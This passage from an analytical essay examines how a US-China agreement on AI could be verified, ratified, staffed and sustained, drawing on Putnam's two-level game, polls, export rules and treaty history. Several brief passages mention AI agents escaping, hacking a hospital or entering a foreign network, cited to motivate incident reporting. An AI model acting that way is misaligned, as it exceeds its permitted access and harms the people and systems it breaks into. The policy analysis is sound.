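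| Compute limits | Where the chips are and how much training they do | Registries, satellites, inspectors, then recording devices and re-runs | For large declared sites, with intrusive access |
| Research limits | What people and AI systems are working on | Whistleblowers, interviews, code reviews | Partly, but small experiments are easy to hide |

Warnings need the least checking, because an honest government usually gains by sending them. Some bans on uses of AI are easier to check than others. Inspectors could examine how an AI company's service treats its users, but they would struggle to check a promise to keep people in charge of weapons. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI weapons even after five years of work, since armed forces would have to reveal how those weapons operate. An army could also change a drone's software the night after an inspection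 to let it choose its own targets.

To check compliance with a ban on a capability, examiners have to know that the model they test is the one people use. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential computing for this kind of work with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot ran safety tests without exposing secrets, but even a secure test can miss a capability that the model has.

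Limits on research are the hardest to check. Scher cites a finding that developers needed less computing power than eight H100s provide to develop about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cluster that small would fall below even MIRI's proposed limit of 16 chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so secret researchers would want to test theirs on bigger clusters. Inspectors could check all training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, which would limit those researchers to hardware they had hidden.

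Scher also guesses that making such research a crime would reduce it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it is of little use for judging a secret government project, whose researchers would be following orders. If AI systems did most of the research, there would be few researchers to interview, and inspectors would again have to rely on looking for chips.

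## Would an agreement survive domestic politics?

Inspectors can check an AI laboratory only while politicians in both countries are willing to admit them. A leader who agrees to inspections has to bargain with a foreign government and, at the same time, with legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups at home. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) calls this a two-level game. A leader may lose office at home over a concession that made sense in the foreign negotiation.

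In Putnam's model, negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, which each side's constituents then accept or reject but can't amend without reopening the talks. Putnam calls this second stage ratification, by which he means any domestic decision needed to endorse a deal or carry it out. A Senate vote counts, and so does the cooperation of trade unions when a government has promised the International Monetary Fund to cut spending. Each side's win-set is the set of all agreements its constituents would accept, and a deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

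Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many laboratory inspections each will accept per year. American constituents would reject an agreement with fewer than 12, and Chinese constituents would reject one with more than 20. Any number from 12 to 20 could pass. If the Senate insisted on at least 25, no agreement would pass, however much the two presidents wanted one.

A small win-set can also be a bargaining advantage. If Chinese negotiators convinced Washington that their security agencies would refuse more than 14 inspections, the deal would have to fall between 12 and 14. American officials used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks, warning Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Both sides therefore have a reason to exaggerate the opposition at home, and if both exaggerate too much, the talks can fail even though an acceptable deal existed.

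Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise for its own gain, from involuntary defection, in which a leader can't get the promise ratified. The penalties in the earlier prisoner's dilemma address only voluntary defection, so they wouldn't help a president who wanted a limit on AI but lost the ratification vote.

Foreign pressure can help a leader at home. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to free its oil prices. They kept almost all their promises. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it alone. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant about a stimulus he privately favoured. An AI agreement would have better prospects if it asked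 each government for something that an influential group there already wanted.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They will hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to WGCU's *Democrats usher in new era* (2026). By 11 November they had also won 237 of the 435 House seats, with 51 races still undecided, as the law firm Akin reported in *A Political Shakeup* (2026). They would still need many Republicans for anything ambitious:

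| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass most laws | 60 in the Senate | Up to 6 senators |
| Approve a treaty | 67 in the Senate | Up to 13 senators |
| Override a veto | 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House | Up to 13 senators and 53 representatives |

Democrats probably wouldn't all support an agreement. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes a party that wants guardrails but is divided over whether to license AI companies, tax them or make them liable for harm. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. House Democrats have already asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

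These Democrats are the American group most like the minorities Putnam described at the Bonn summit. They want the domestic reporting that an incident channel with China would need, and a Chinese request for prompt warnings could help them argue for it. But Trump could veto a reporting law, and the companies can ignore a request that has no law behind it.

According to the National Law Review, the AI measures before Congress with the best chance of passing are children's online safety and chip export controls, because both parties support them. Beijing strongly opposes the export controls.

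Many China hawks believe the United States has been too trusting before. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration as cases that led to deals Washington came to regret. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the Biden administration, told the newspaper that the Trump administration should be "clear-eyed" in AI diplomacy with China and put American interests first. Hawks who accept this history will want proof that China is complying before the United States gives anything up.

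Opinion in Washington can change, though. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta told the same newspaper that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. The two governments held their first round of talks four months later.

### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, his administration tightened the limits on Chinese companies' access to American chips. The United States already banned sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres elsewhere. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give companies from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the threshold with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By MIRI's figures,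 a cluster of that size would exceed the draft treaty's training cap in about 16 days, so Chinese developers could still run substantial projects under the rule.

Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences now, because the administration thinks buyers there are more likely to divert the chips. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers must identify who is using the chips. Those records could help inspectors check compliance with a limit on training, but Beijing would have little reason to trust a list Washington compiled to restrict Chinese companies.

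The rule came out of a dispute within the administration. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. The Commerce Department then said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule, according to The Vanguard USA. Bessent also leads the AI talks with China. Putnam proposed treating "the state" as a plural noun for cases like this one, because the people who run it rarely agree on what the national interest requires.

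Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology just before meetings with Xi, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads*. This time China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The episode is good evidence that a warning channel can coexist with a fight over chips. A limit on training would be much harder to separate from that fight, because China could ask why it should accept a cap while Washington also controlled its access to hardware.

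Congress may prevent Trump from offering China chips in exchange for an agreement. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access to chips. ETV Bharat reported that senators had proposed bills to let Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China, track the chips and make allies match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If Congress gained the power to review licences, it could block the concession that would do most to widen the range of agreements that could win domestic approval in China.

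### Companies that have to cooperate

American AI companies would have to carry out much of any agreement. They run the models, employ most of the experts and hold the records that inspectors would want. Chatham House, a London research institute, points out that companies profit from resisting transparency rules, verification and limits on capability, while competition rewards secrecy and speed. Regulators often lack the computing power and expertise to test a company's claims independently.

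Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both endorsed pacing AI development, so the companies are not all opposed. An agreement could benefit them by restraining their Chinese competitors too. But supporting a slower pace in general is easier than letting a foreign inspector read the company's code. Like the unions in Putnam's example, a company could defeat an agreement after the government had signed it, by cooperating slowly and disputing every request.

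### What Beijing could accept

Putnam's model doesn't require a ratification vote, so it can apply to China, where leaders have little reason to fear losing one. He notes that the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930. In China, the armed forces, the security agencies, the ministries and the AI companies could all obstruct an agreement without openly defying Xi. Outsiders see very little of the arguments among these groups, so estimates of China's win-set depend heavily on what its officials say and what foreign negotiators remember.

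Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. This would rule out the inspectors that Choussat and Khoja want to place inside AI companies, but not necessarily devices that report only whether a developer kept the rules. If Beijing trusted such devices, they could widen the range of agreements that could win domestic approval in China.

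Jake Sullivan has remarked that Beijing sees American limits as a trap, and a hypothetical example helps explain why. Suppose the largest American training runs use 10 units of computing and the largest Chinese runs use 3. Freezing both at their present size would make the American lead permanent, so Beijing would refuse. A common cap of 5 would halve the largest American runs while letting the Chinese ones grow, so American hawks would reject it. A cap of 2 would bind both countries, but the United States would have to cut its runs by much more.

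China's own aims affect what it would demand. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races and care most about using AI throughout their economy. If he is right, China would give up relatively little by accepting a cap on only the most powerful systems. Remler thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another path. He said many Chinese technologists had been impressed by Anthropic's Mythos model "to the point of despair". In that case, Beijing would want more chips before it accepted any limit.

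In Shenzhen, Xi said the two sides should manage disagreements constructively to keep conflicts from escalating, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Zhu Feng, dean of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but warned that it would not change America's decision to compete with China, and that "we need not harbour excessive illusions". This is only one scholar's view, but it is consistent with a government that would accept a small agreement and expect the chip controls to continue.

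The economist Alicia García-Herrero told the newspaper that Trump was Xi's "best option". William Yang of the International Crisis Group said Democrats were signalling that they would press for strict controls on advanced chips, and that Beijing expected trouble. Xi may therefore want to settle what he can with Trump quickly. But he has reason to give little in return if he expects Congress to undo the parts he values.

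The next table shows what the main groups could block, gain and demand. Most of the demands are inferences from each group's interests, because few of the groups have published a position on a US-China agreement.

| Group | How it could block a deal | What it could gain | What it would probably demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican senators | Refuse the votes for a treaty | Evidence about Chinese projects | Inspections in China and no easing of chip controls |
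| Democratic majority | Refuse funding | Support for domestic safety rules | Binding duties on American companies |
| American AI companies | Lobby against it or cooperate slowly | Restraint on Chinese competitors | Protection for code and model weights |
| Xi and the security agencies | Refuse access | Warning of American accidents and some restraint on the leader | Secrecy for Chinese models and more access to chips |
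| Chinese AI companies | Cooperate slowly or hide work | Better hardware | A limit that lets them catch up |

An incident channel meets few of these demands but also threatens few of the groups, which is probably why the two governments could agree on one. A verified limit would need to meet nearly all of the demands at once.

### What voters say

A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27 per cent think the pace is about right and 8 per cent think it is too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

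Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI than on many other issues. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans were more likely to give high priority to competing with China. A Republican senator who backed a slowdown would therefore have some support among the party's voters, though not a clear majority.

Another poll, which YouGov conducted for CBS News on 16–18 September 2026, made the rivalry with China more prominent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed (margin of error 2.5 points) thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common wish was to slow it down.

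The United States would find it difficult to slow down and also go faster than China unless China slowed down too. These voters might welcome a mutual limit for that reason, or they might drop their support for a slowdown as soon as an opponent said the United States would lose its lead. The two polls can't show which they would do, because the questions and respondents were different and neither poll measured support for an agreement with China.

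A pollster could test this by splitting a sample of 2,000 people at random. Half would hear a proposal for a verified US-China limit, and half the same proposal plus a warning that China might take the lead. If 65 per cent supported the plain version and 50 per cent the version with the warning, the warning would have reduced support by 15 points, give or take about 4. Opponents of a treaty would repeat that warning constantly, so the lower figure would better indicate whether senators could safely vote for it.

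Much less is known about Chinese opinion. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. People may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. And those who like AI products may still want governments to prevent a dangerous accident, so the survey is weak evidence of how they would view a treaty. Chinese leaders probably have better information from private polling and monitoring the internet, but they can also shape opinion through state media before announcing a deal.

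### Can a hawk make the deal?

A leader known for toughness may find it easier to win acceptance for an agreement at home. The usual example is Richard Nixon, a firm anti-communist who visited China in 1972. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested this idea with survey experiments on public reactions to presidents who seek reconciliation with a foreign enemy. Some of the presidents had a reputation as hawks, who favour military solutions, and others as doves, who favour diplomacy. Hawks were better placed at home to begin a reconciliation. One likely reason is that voters take a hawk's support as a sign that the policy is sound. They may also conclude that the hawk is more moderate than they had thought.

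The same reputation can be a handicap abroad. In 2021, researchers told American adults a story about a Russian leader who closed one of his country's Arctic military bases, and asked whether the United States should close some of its own. The story described the leader as either a hawk or a dove, chosen at random. Among 2,186 people who read that the United States was stronger in the Arctic, about 30 per cent supported closing bases in response to a hawk and about 46 per cent in response to a dove. Respondents were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. Among 2,389 other people who read that Russia was stronger there, only about 17 per cent supported closing bases in response to a hawk, and the share was less than 3 points higher for a dove.

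When Russia closed most of its Arctic bases instead of one, support for a response rose from 37 to 45 per cent in the first sample and from 18 to 44 per cent in the second. But the larger concession did not significantly shrink the dove's advantage. A hawk who wants an agreement may need to give up something substantial and still face more suspicion than a dove would.

Trump only partly fits the experiments. He opposes global AI rules and his administration wrote the chip rule, but he also calls Xi a friend. His hostility to regulation might reassure Republicans who would reject the same agreement from a Democrat. It would do less to reassure the public as a whole, since 67 per cent of Americans in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI. None of these experiments tested an AI agreement, and the 2021 ones measured American reactions, so they are only weak evidence of how Xi would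 respond.

### Why the United States left two agreements

A deal that wins domestic approval in both countries can lose it later, because the audiences change. The United States has recently left two arms control agreements that earlier presidents had considered successes. One was the 2015 deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other was the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

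| | Iran deal | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political commitment | Treaty |
| Support in the Senate | 42 senators, enough to block a vote of disapproval | Approved by 93 votes to 5 |
| Was the other side complying when Washington left? | Yes, according to international inspectors | No, according to the United States and its allies |
| US withdrawal | 2018 | 2019 |
| How long the United States stayed | Under three years | 31 years |

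Barack Obama needed only enough senators to stop Congress from blocking the Iran deal. No Republican senator supported it, and Chuck Schumer, who now leads the Senate Democrats, was one of four Democrats who opposed it. When Trump took office, he could leave the deal without offending his own party. Iran's compliance did not save the deal, because critics objected mainly to what it left out, including missiles and permanent limits on enrichment. A modest AI agreement would be open to the same criticism from people who wanted a tougher one.

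Republicans and Democrats both supported the INF Treaty, and five presidents kept the United States in it. Its value to Washington then declined. The United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, and China, which had never joined, built up a large force of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. An AI limit that covered only the United States and China could weaken in the same way if developers in a third country caught up.

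The Senate's approval of the INF Treaty did not stop Trump from withdrawing from it without a vote in Congress. The 93 votes for the treaty mattered more as a sign of how many politicians would have objected to an earlier withdrawal. An AI agreement signed by Trump alone would start badly by that measure. If Democrats saw it as his deal and Republicans merely tolerated it, the next president could abandon it with little political opposition.

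Chatham House thinks that lasting international rules on AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes more politically damaging than cooperating. A crisis could widen the range of agreements that each country could approve domestically, but that range might narrow again as people forgot the crisis. If an agreement had a one in four chance of ending each time a new president took office, it would have about a 42 per cent chance of surviving three new presidents. An incident channel that ended after eight years would still have been useful while it lasted, but a halt on training that ended after eight years might leave both countries with better chips and algorithms than when it began, and a strong incentive to use them immediately.

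Parts of an agreement can last longer if each country puts them into its own law. In practice, a US president can withdraw from a treaty unilaterally but needs Congress to repeal a statute. If American companies had a legal duty to report serious AI incidents, US officials would keep receiving those reports even after a president stopped sharing them with Beijing.

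## Who would run an agreement, and how soon?

If American companies had a duty to report AI incidents, some agency would have to receive the reports and decide what to tell Beijing. Neither government has an obvious candidate for this kind of role. Asia Society, a New York non-profit, examined both bureaucracies in 2026 and found what it calls an expertise-authority gap in each: the people who understand frontier models have little power over them, and most of the officials with power can't evaluate a model. Asia Society thinks this gap may hold up the US-China dialogue sooner than mistrust does.

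| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISSI; Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| Judging security threats | National Security Agency; National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; armed forces |
| Controlling companies | Commerce Department, through export controls | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |
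| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; White House science office | Industry ministry; economic planning commission |
| Negotiating | Treasury; State Department | Vice Premier He Lifeng; foreign and commerce ministries |
| Final decisions | Trump | Xi and senior party leaders |

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has more experience of testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. Five leading developers voluntarily let it test their models, but it can't stop a release. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its findings.

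The White House planned to bring three senior CAISSI officials under its own science and cyber advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This could narrow the gap by putting specialists closer to the people who make decisions. It would also make their findings look more political, giving Beijing more reason to dismiss an unfavourable test of a Chinese model. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If Congress hasn't passed the bill by 3 January, when the new Congress begins, its supporters will have to start again.

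In China, developers must register generative AI services with the CAC and pass its security assessments before offering them to the public. Washington lacks the power to require this. The CAC mainly controls online information, though, and doesn't specialize in the dangers of frontier models. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes. It has no official authority and does no testing itself, although some of its members do.

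This makes it hard for each side to know whom to talk to. Suppose CAISI wanted to agree with China on how to test models for hacking ability. China's foreign ministry could send a delegation, but it can't give orders to the security ministries. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could discuss methods but not commit the government to them. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has specialists, but Washington put it on an export blacklist in 2025. Chinese researchers say they can't assess a system's safety without access to the model, and many in Washington hear this as a request for American technology.

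The two sides also differ in what they can disclose. A Chinese standards committee has published a framework that grades AI risks, including loss of control and help with weapons. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, the test for which American models need special attention is classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished a wider voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September. American negotiators would therefore find it awkward to discuss how to grade AI risks, the first item on the Chinese agenda for November.

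Asia Society suggests starting with nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, because neither government wants these abilities to spread. The Energy Department could contribute, as its nuclear security agency and laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in top-secret facilities since April 2024.

### What Washington would know

The US government has begun to set up some of the domestic reporting that an incident channel needs. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share software flaws found by advanced AI (Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). That should help a hospital repair its systems, but sharing a flaw is different from a company reporting that its own AI agent has broken into the hospital.

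Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, first met on 15 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and hacks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reported that the group's charter also raises the question of whether the law should require those warnings. The group has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be 12 February 2027 if the count began at its first meeting. Congress would still have to pass any new reporting law after that.

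### The White House Accord

For now, the administration relies mainly on promises by companies. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Each company promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls on its models' abilities and behaviour, partly to stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team to make sure the controls work;
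- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The signatories set dates only on 3 December, when they met officials from the Super Intelligence Force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quoted them from the White House statement:

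| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors would therefore start a month before the companies have to agree on minimum standards. No government body appoints the auditors, and the Accord sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) pointed out. Two auditors could approve very different controls.

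The Accord could still be useful to a foreign government. A company with a dedicated team is more likely to notice that one of its agents has escaped, and OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach. If the company chose to share an auditor's report, that would also be better evidence than its own assurance.

But a foreign government would have no right to see the report. Suppose an auditor found in March 2027 that a model had entered a Chinese network. The auditor would tell the board committee, but nothing in the four layers would require the company to tell the US government, let alone China's. Clayton has said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might sue a firm that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but China could not bring such a case. Seventeen Chinese companies made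 their own voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The US government would hardly accept those as proof of what happens in Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese government has as much reason to doubt the Accord.

### Three legal forms

The two governments could put their own promises in a political commitment, an executive agreement or a treaty. An executive agreement binds the United States under international law without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The president can make some on his own authority, and others require a law passed by both houses of Congress.

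| Form | Speed | How far it binds | How the United States leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Immediate, as with the Lima understanding of 2024 | Politically only | It stops keeping the promise |
| Executive agreement | Immediate if the president can act alone; the Incidents at Sea Agreement took effect on signature in 1972 | Under international law | The president gives notice, six months in that case |
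| Treaty | Ten months for New START, from signature in April 2010 to February 2011 | Under international law, and as federal law if it needs no further legislation | The president gives notice, six months for the INF Treaty |

A political commitment can be so loose that it is unclear whether one exists. For example, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), mentions only Xi's general call for human control.

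An executive agreement would suit an incident channel, because the president already controls the officials who would send the messages. A cap on training would be harder to adopt this way. Under a 1961 law, a president who promises to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way needs either a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers would argue over whether an AI model counts as an armament, and a president who lost that argument would have to withdraw the promise.

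None of the three forms automatically gives officials power over companies. In 2023, Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Legislation lasts longer but takes time. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing law 18 months later, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000.

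### Four possible hosts

A bilateral commission would be the easiest to set up. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to create a Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The AI talks gained experienced negotiators and access to both leaders by being held within trade consultations, but this also exposes them to trade disputes, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A separate commission could keep meeting if the truce collapsed, but would still have no obvious way to warn a third country such as Australia.

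The network of safety institutes already has people who test models together, so it could develop common methods quickly. But China isn't a member, and an institute can't promise to block a release abroad if it lacks the power to block one in its own country.

A UN agency could reach nearly every country, and an existing one can act fast. Governments negotiated the convention on nuclear accidents at the IAEA, and it took effect six months after Chernobyl. But the IAEA already employed nuclear specialists, while no UN agency has comparable experience of testing frontier models. The US government is also unenthusiastic, and took part in the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI only at the working level, according to Brookings.

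A new body could have exactly the staff and powers its members wanted, but it would take the longest to create. The last column in the next table uses the estimate, from the earlier discussion of training caps, that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Body or agreement | Start | In operation or in force | Time taken | Fall in computation needed over that time |
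|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline | Agreed June 1963 | August 1963 | 10 weeks | 1.2 times |
| US-China Board of Trade | Agreed May 2026 | November 2026 | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| Network of safety institutes | Announced May 2024 | November 2024 | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| Nuclear accident convention | Chernobyl, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| IAEA | Proposed December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | 55 times |
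| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months | 110 times |

If an AI treaty took as long to go from signing to taking effect as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP to train at signing would need only about 9 × 10^22 when the treaty took effect. A new body therefore needs the authority to change its own thresholds.

The IAEA was even slower than these dates suggest, since it adopted its first rules for inspecting nuclear material only in 1961. The chemical weapons inspectorate started faster because its members set up a preparatory commission that recruited and trained inspectors before the convention took effect. Inspections then began within weeks. Governments could do the same for AI while they are still arguing about a limit.

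Asia Society expects the US-China process to take at least one to two years. It predicts several linked channels rather than a single treaty, with technical bodies comparing tests and senior officials supervising them.

### The smallest staff that would work

The staffing figures here are rough estimates, intended to show the scale of each job.

| Agreement | Staff | Powers | Information that has to flow |
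|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | About 10 per country | To receive company reports and send a warning without waiting for ministers | Incident details, from company to government to rival |
| Shared safety methods | A dozen testers per country | To discuss procedures with the other side | Test procedures, without dangerous questions or model weights |
| Ban on a military use | A few defence officials per country | To write the rule into military orders | The text of those orders and a yearly review |
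| Ban on a capability | About 80 testers per country | To demand access to a model and block its release | Test results and enough detail to repeat the test |
| Standards among willing states | A small secretariat and shared auditors | To certify regulators, with members enforcing trade rules | Audit reports on each member |
| Verified limit | About 180 inspectors, plus analysts | To enter sites, read records and stop a training run | Chip locations and training records |

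To handle warnings, each government needs an engineer and a duty officer who speaks the other side's language available at all times. After leave and training, one person covers about 35 of the week's 168 hours, so each post takes five people and the two posts take ten. Hiring them would be easier than deciding which agency they work for and authorizing them to send messages at any hour.

To estimate the staff needed to enforce a ban on capabilities, suppose developers in one country release 24 important models a year. If examiners test each model for four dangers, and each test takes five people two months, the work requires 960 person-months a year, or 80 full-time staff. At $250,000 each, their salaries would total $20 million, a small fraction of what companies spend on a single frontier model. CAISSI's entire budget would pay for only 40 of them and leave nothing for computing. Giving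 examiners the power to block a release would be much harder than paying them, because in the United States it would almost certainly take a new law.

The number of inspectors needed to verify a limit depends mostly on how many sites it covers. There may be about 20,000 data centres large enough to matter under MIRI's low cap. If a pair of inspectors can visit 50 a year, visiting every site annually would take 800 inspectors, while visiting a random tenth would take 80. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at ten leading laboratories would take another 100. The chemical weapons inspectorate employs about 500 people, so these numbers are manageable. The inspectors' powers would be more contentious. Since the largest data centres could pass MIRI's cap within hours, inspectors would need authority to stop a suspicious training run before either government had discussed it.

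## Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Neither the United States nor China is close to letting foreign inspectors stop a training run. Supporters of smaller measures, such as the incident channel of September 2026, often appeal to the stepping-stone hypothesis, which holds that a small agreement makes a larger one more likely. They reason that officials learn which of the other side's claims are reliable, and that an office set up to exchange warnings can later take on harder work.

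Under the substitute hypothesis, a small agreement makes a large one less likely. Leaders can claim to have dealt with the problem, which eases the pressure on them, and companies may take more risks because they think a safeguard exists.

Suppose a verified limit would be worth 100 points and has a 10 per cent chance of happening this decade, while an incident channel is worth 3 points by itself. If the channel raises the chance of a limit to 15 per cent, its total value is 8 points (3 + 5). If it lowers the chance to 5 per cent, its total value is −2 points (3 − 5). Someone who thinks a limit is nearly impossible either way can ignore this effect and value the channel at 3 points.

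A small agreement might also have no effect on whether a larger one follows. If the same scare led governments to sign both, one after the other, the first would appear to have led to the second.

### What a good record proves

States keep most of their treaties, usually without anyone threatening to punish them. The international law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that breaches mostly come from vague wording or a lack of means to comply, and that governments should treat them as problems to solve together. That would fit the stepping-stone hypothesis, because states that get into the habit of keeping easy promises could go on to keep harder ones.

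In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who finds that orchestras with few rehearsals play no more wrong notes than others, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise mostly choose treaties they expect to keep.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes states' behaviour from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each would gain by cheating on a deal to cut them. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. By this logic, five years of perfect compliance with an incident channel would be weak evidence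 that either government would keep a cap on training, since both would have wanted to send most of the warnings anyway.

Enforcement has tended to grow as agreements get deeper. Under the old world trade rules, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also removed that veto. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. The correlation doesn't prove that enforcement made deeper agreements possible, and Downs and colleagues accept that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement has.

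One account of efforts to limit oil pollution shows how a weak agreement can become a strong one. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where few people were watching. The limits largely failed, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments changed what they measured and began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which port officials could check. A ship without the right certificate could be detained at a cost of about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

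### Many members or large gains

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines which agreements can last when no higher authority makes states join or stay. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the simplest version of the argument. In it, five countries each choose whether to restrain themselves. A country that does so loses 4 points but gives 3 points to each of the five, including itself.

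A country that acts alone loses a point (3 − 4), so none does. Two that act together get 2 points each (6 − 4), while the other three get 6 each for doing nothing. A third country would get 5 by joining (9 − 4) rather than 6, so it stays out. Neither member leaves, because the other would then stop too and both would get nothing.

If the cost rises to 14 points, four members would each lose 2 points (12 − 14), so the agreement works only if all five countries join. Any country that left would end the agreement, so all five stay and each gains 1 point.

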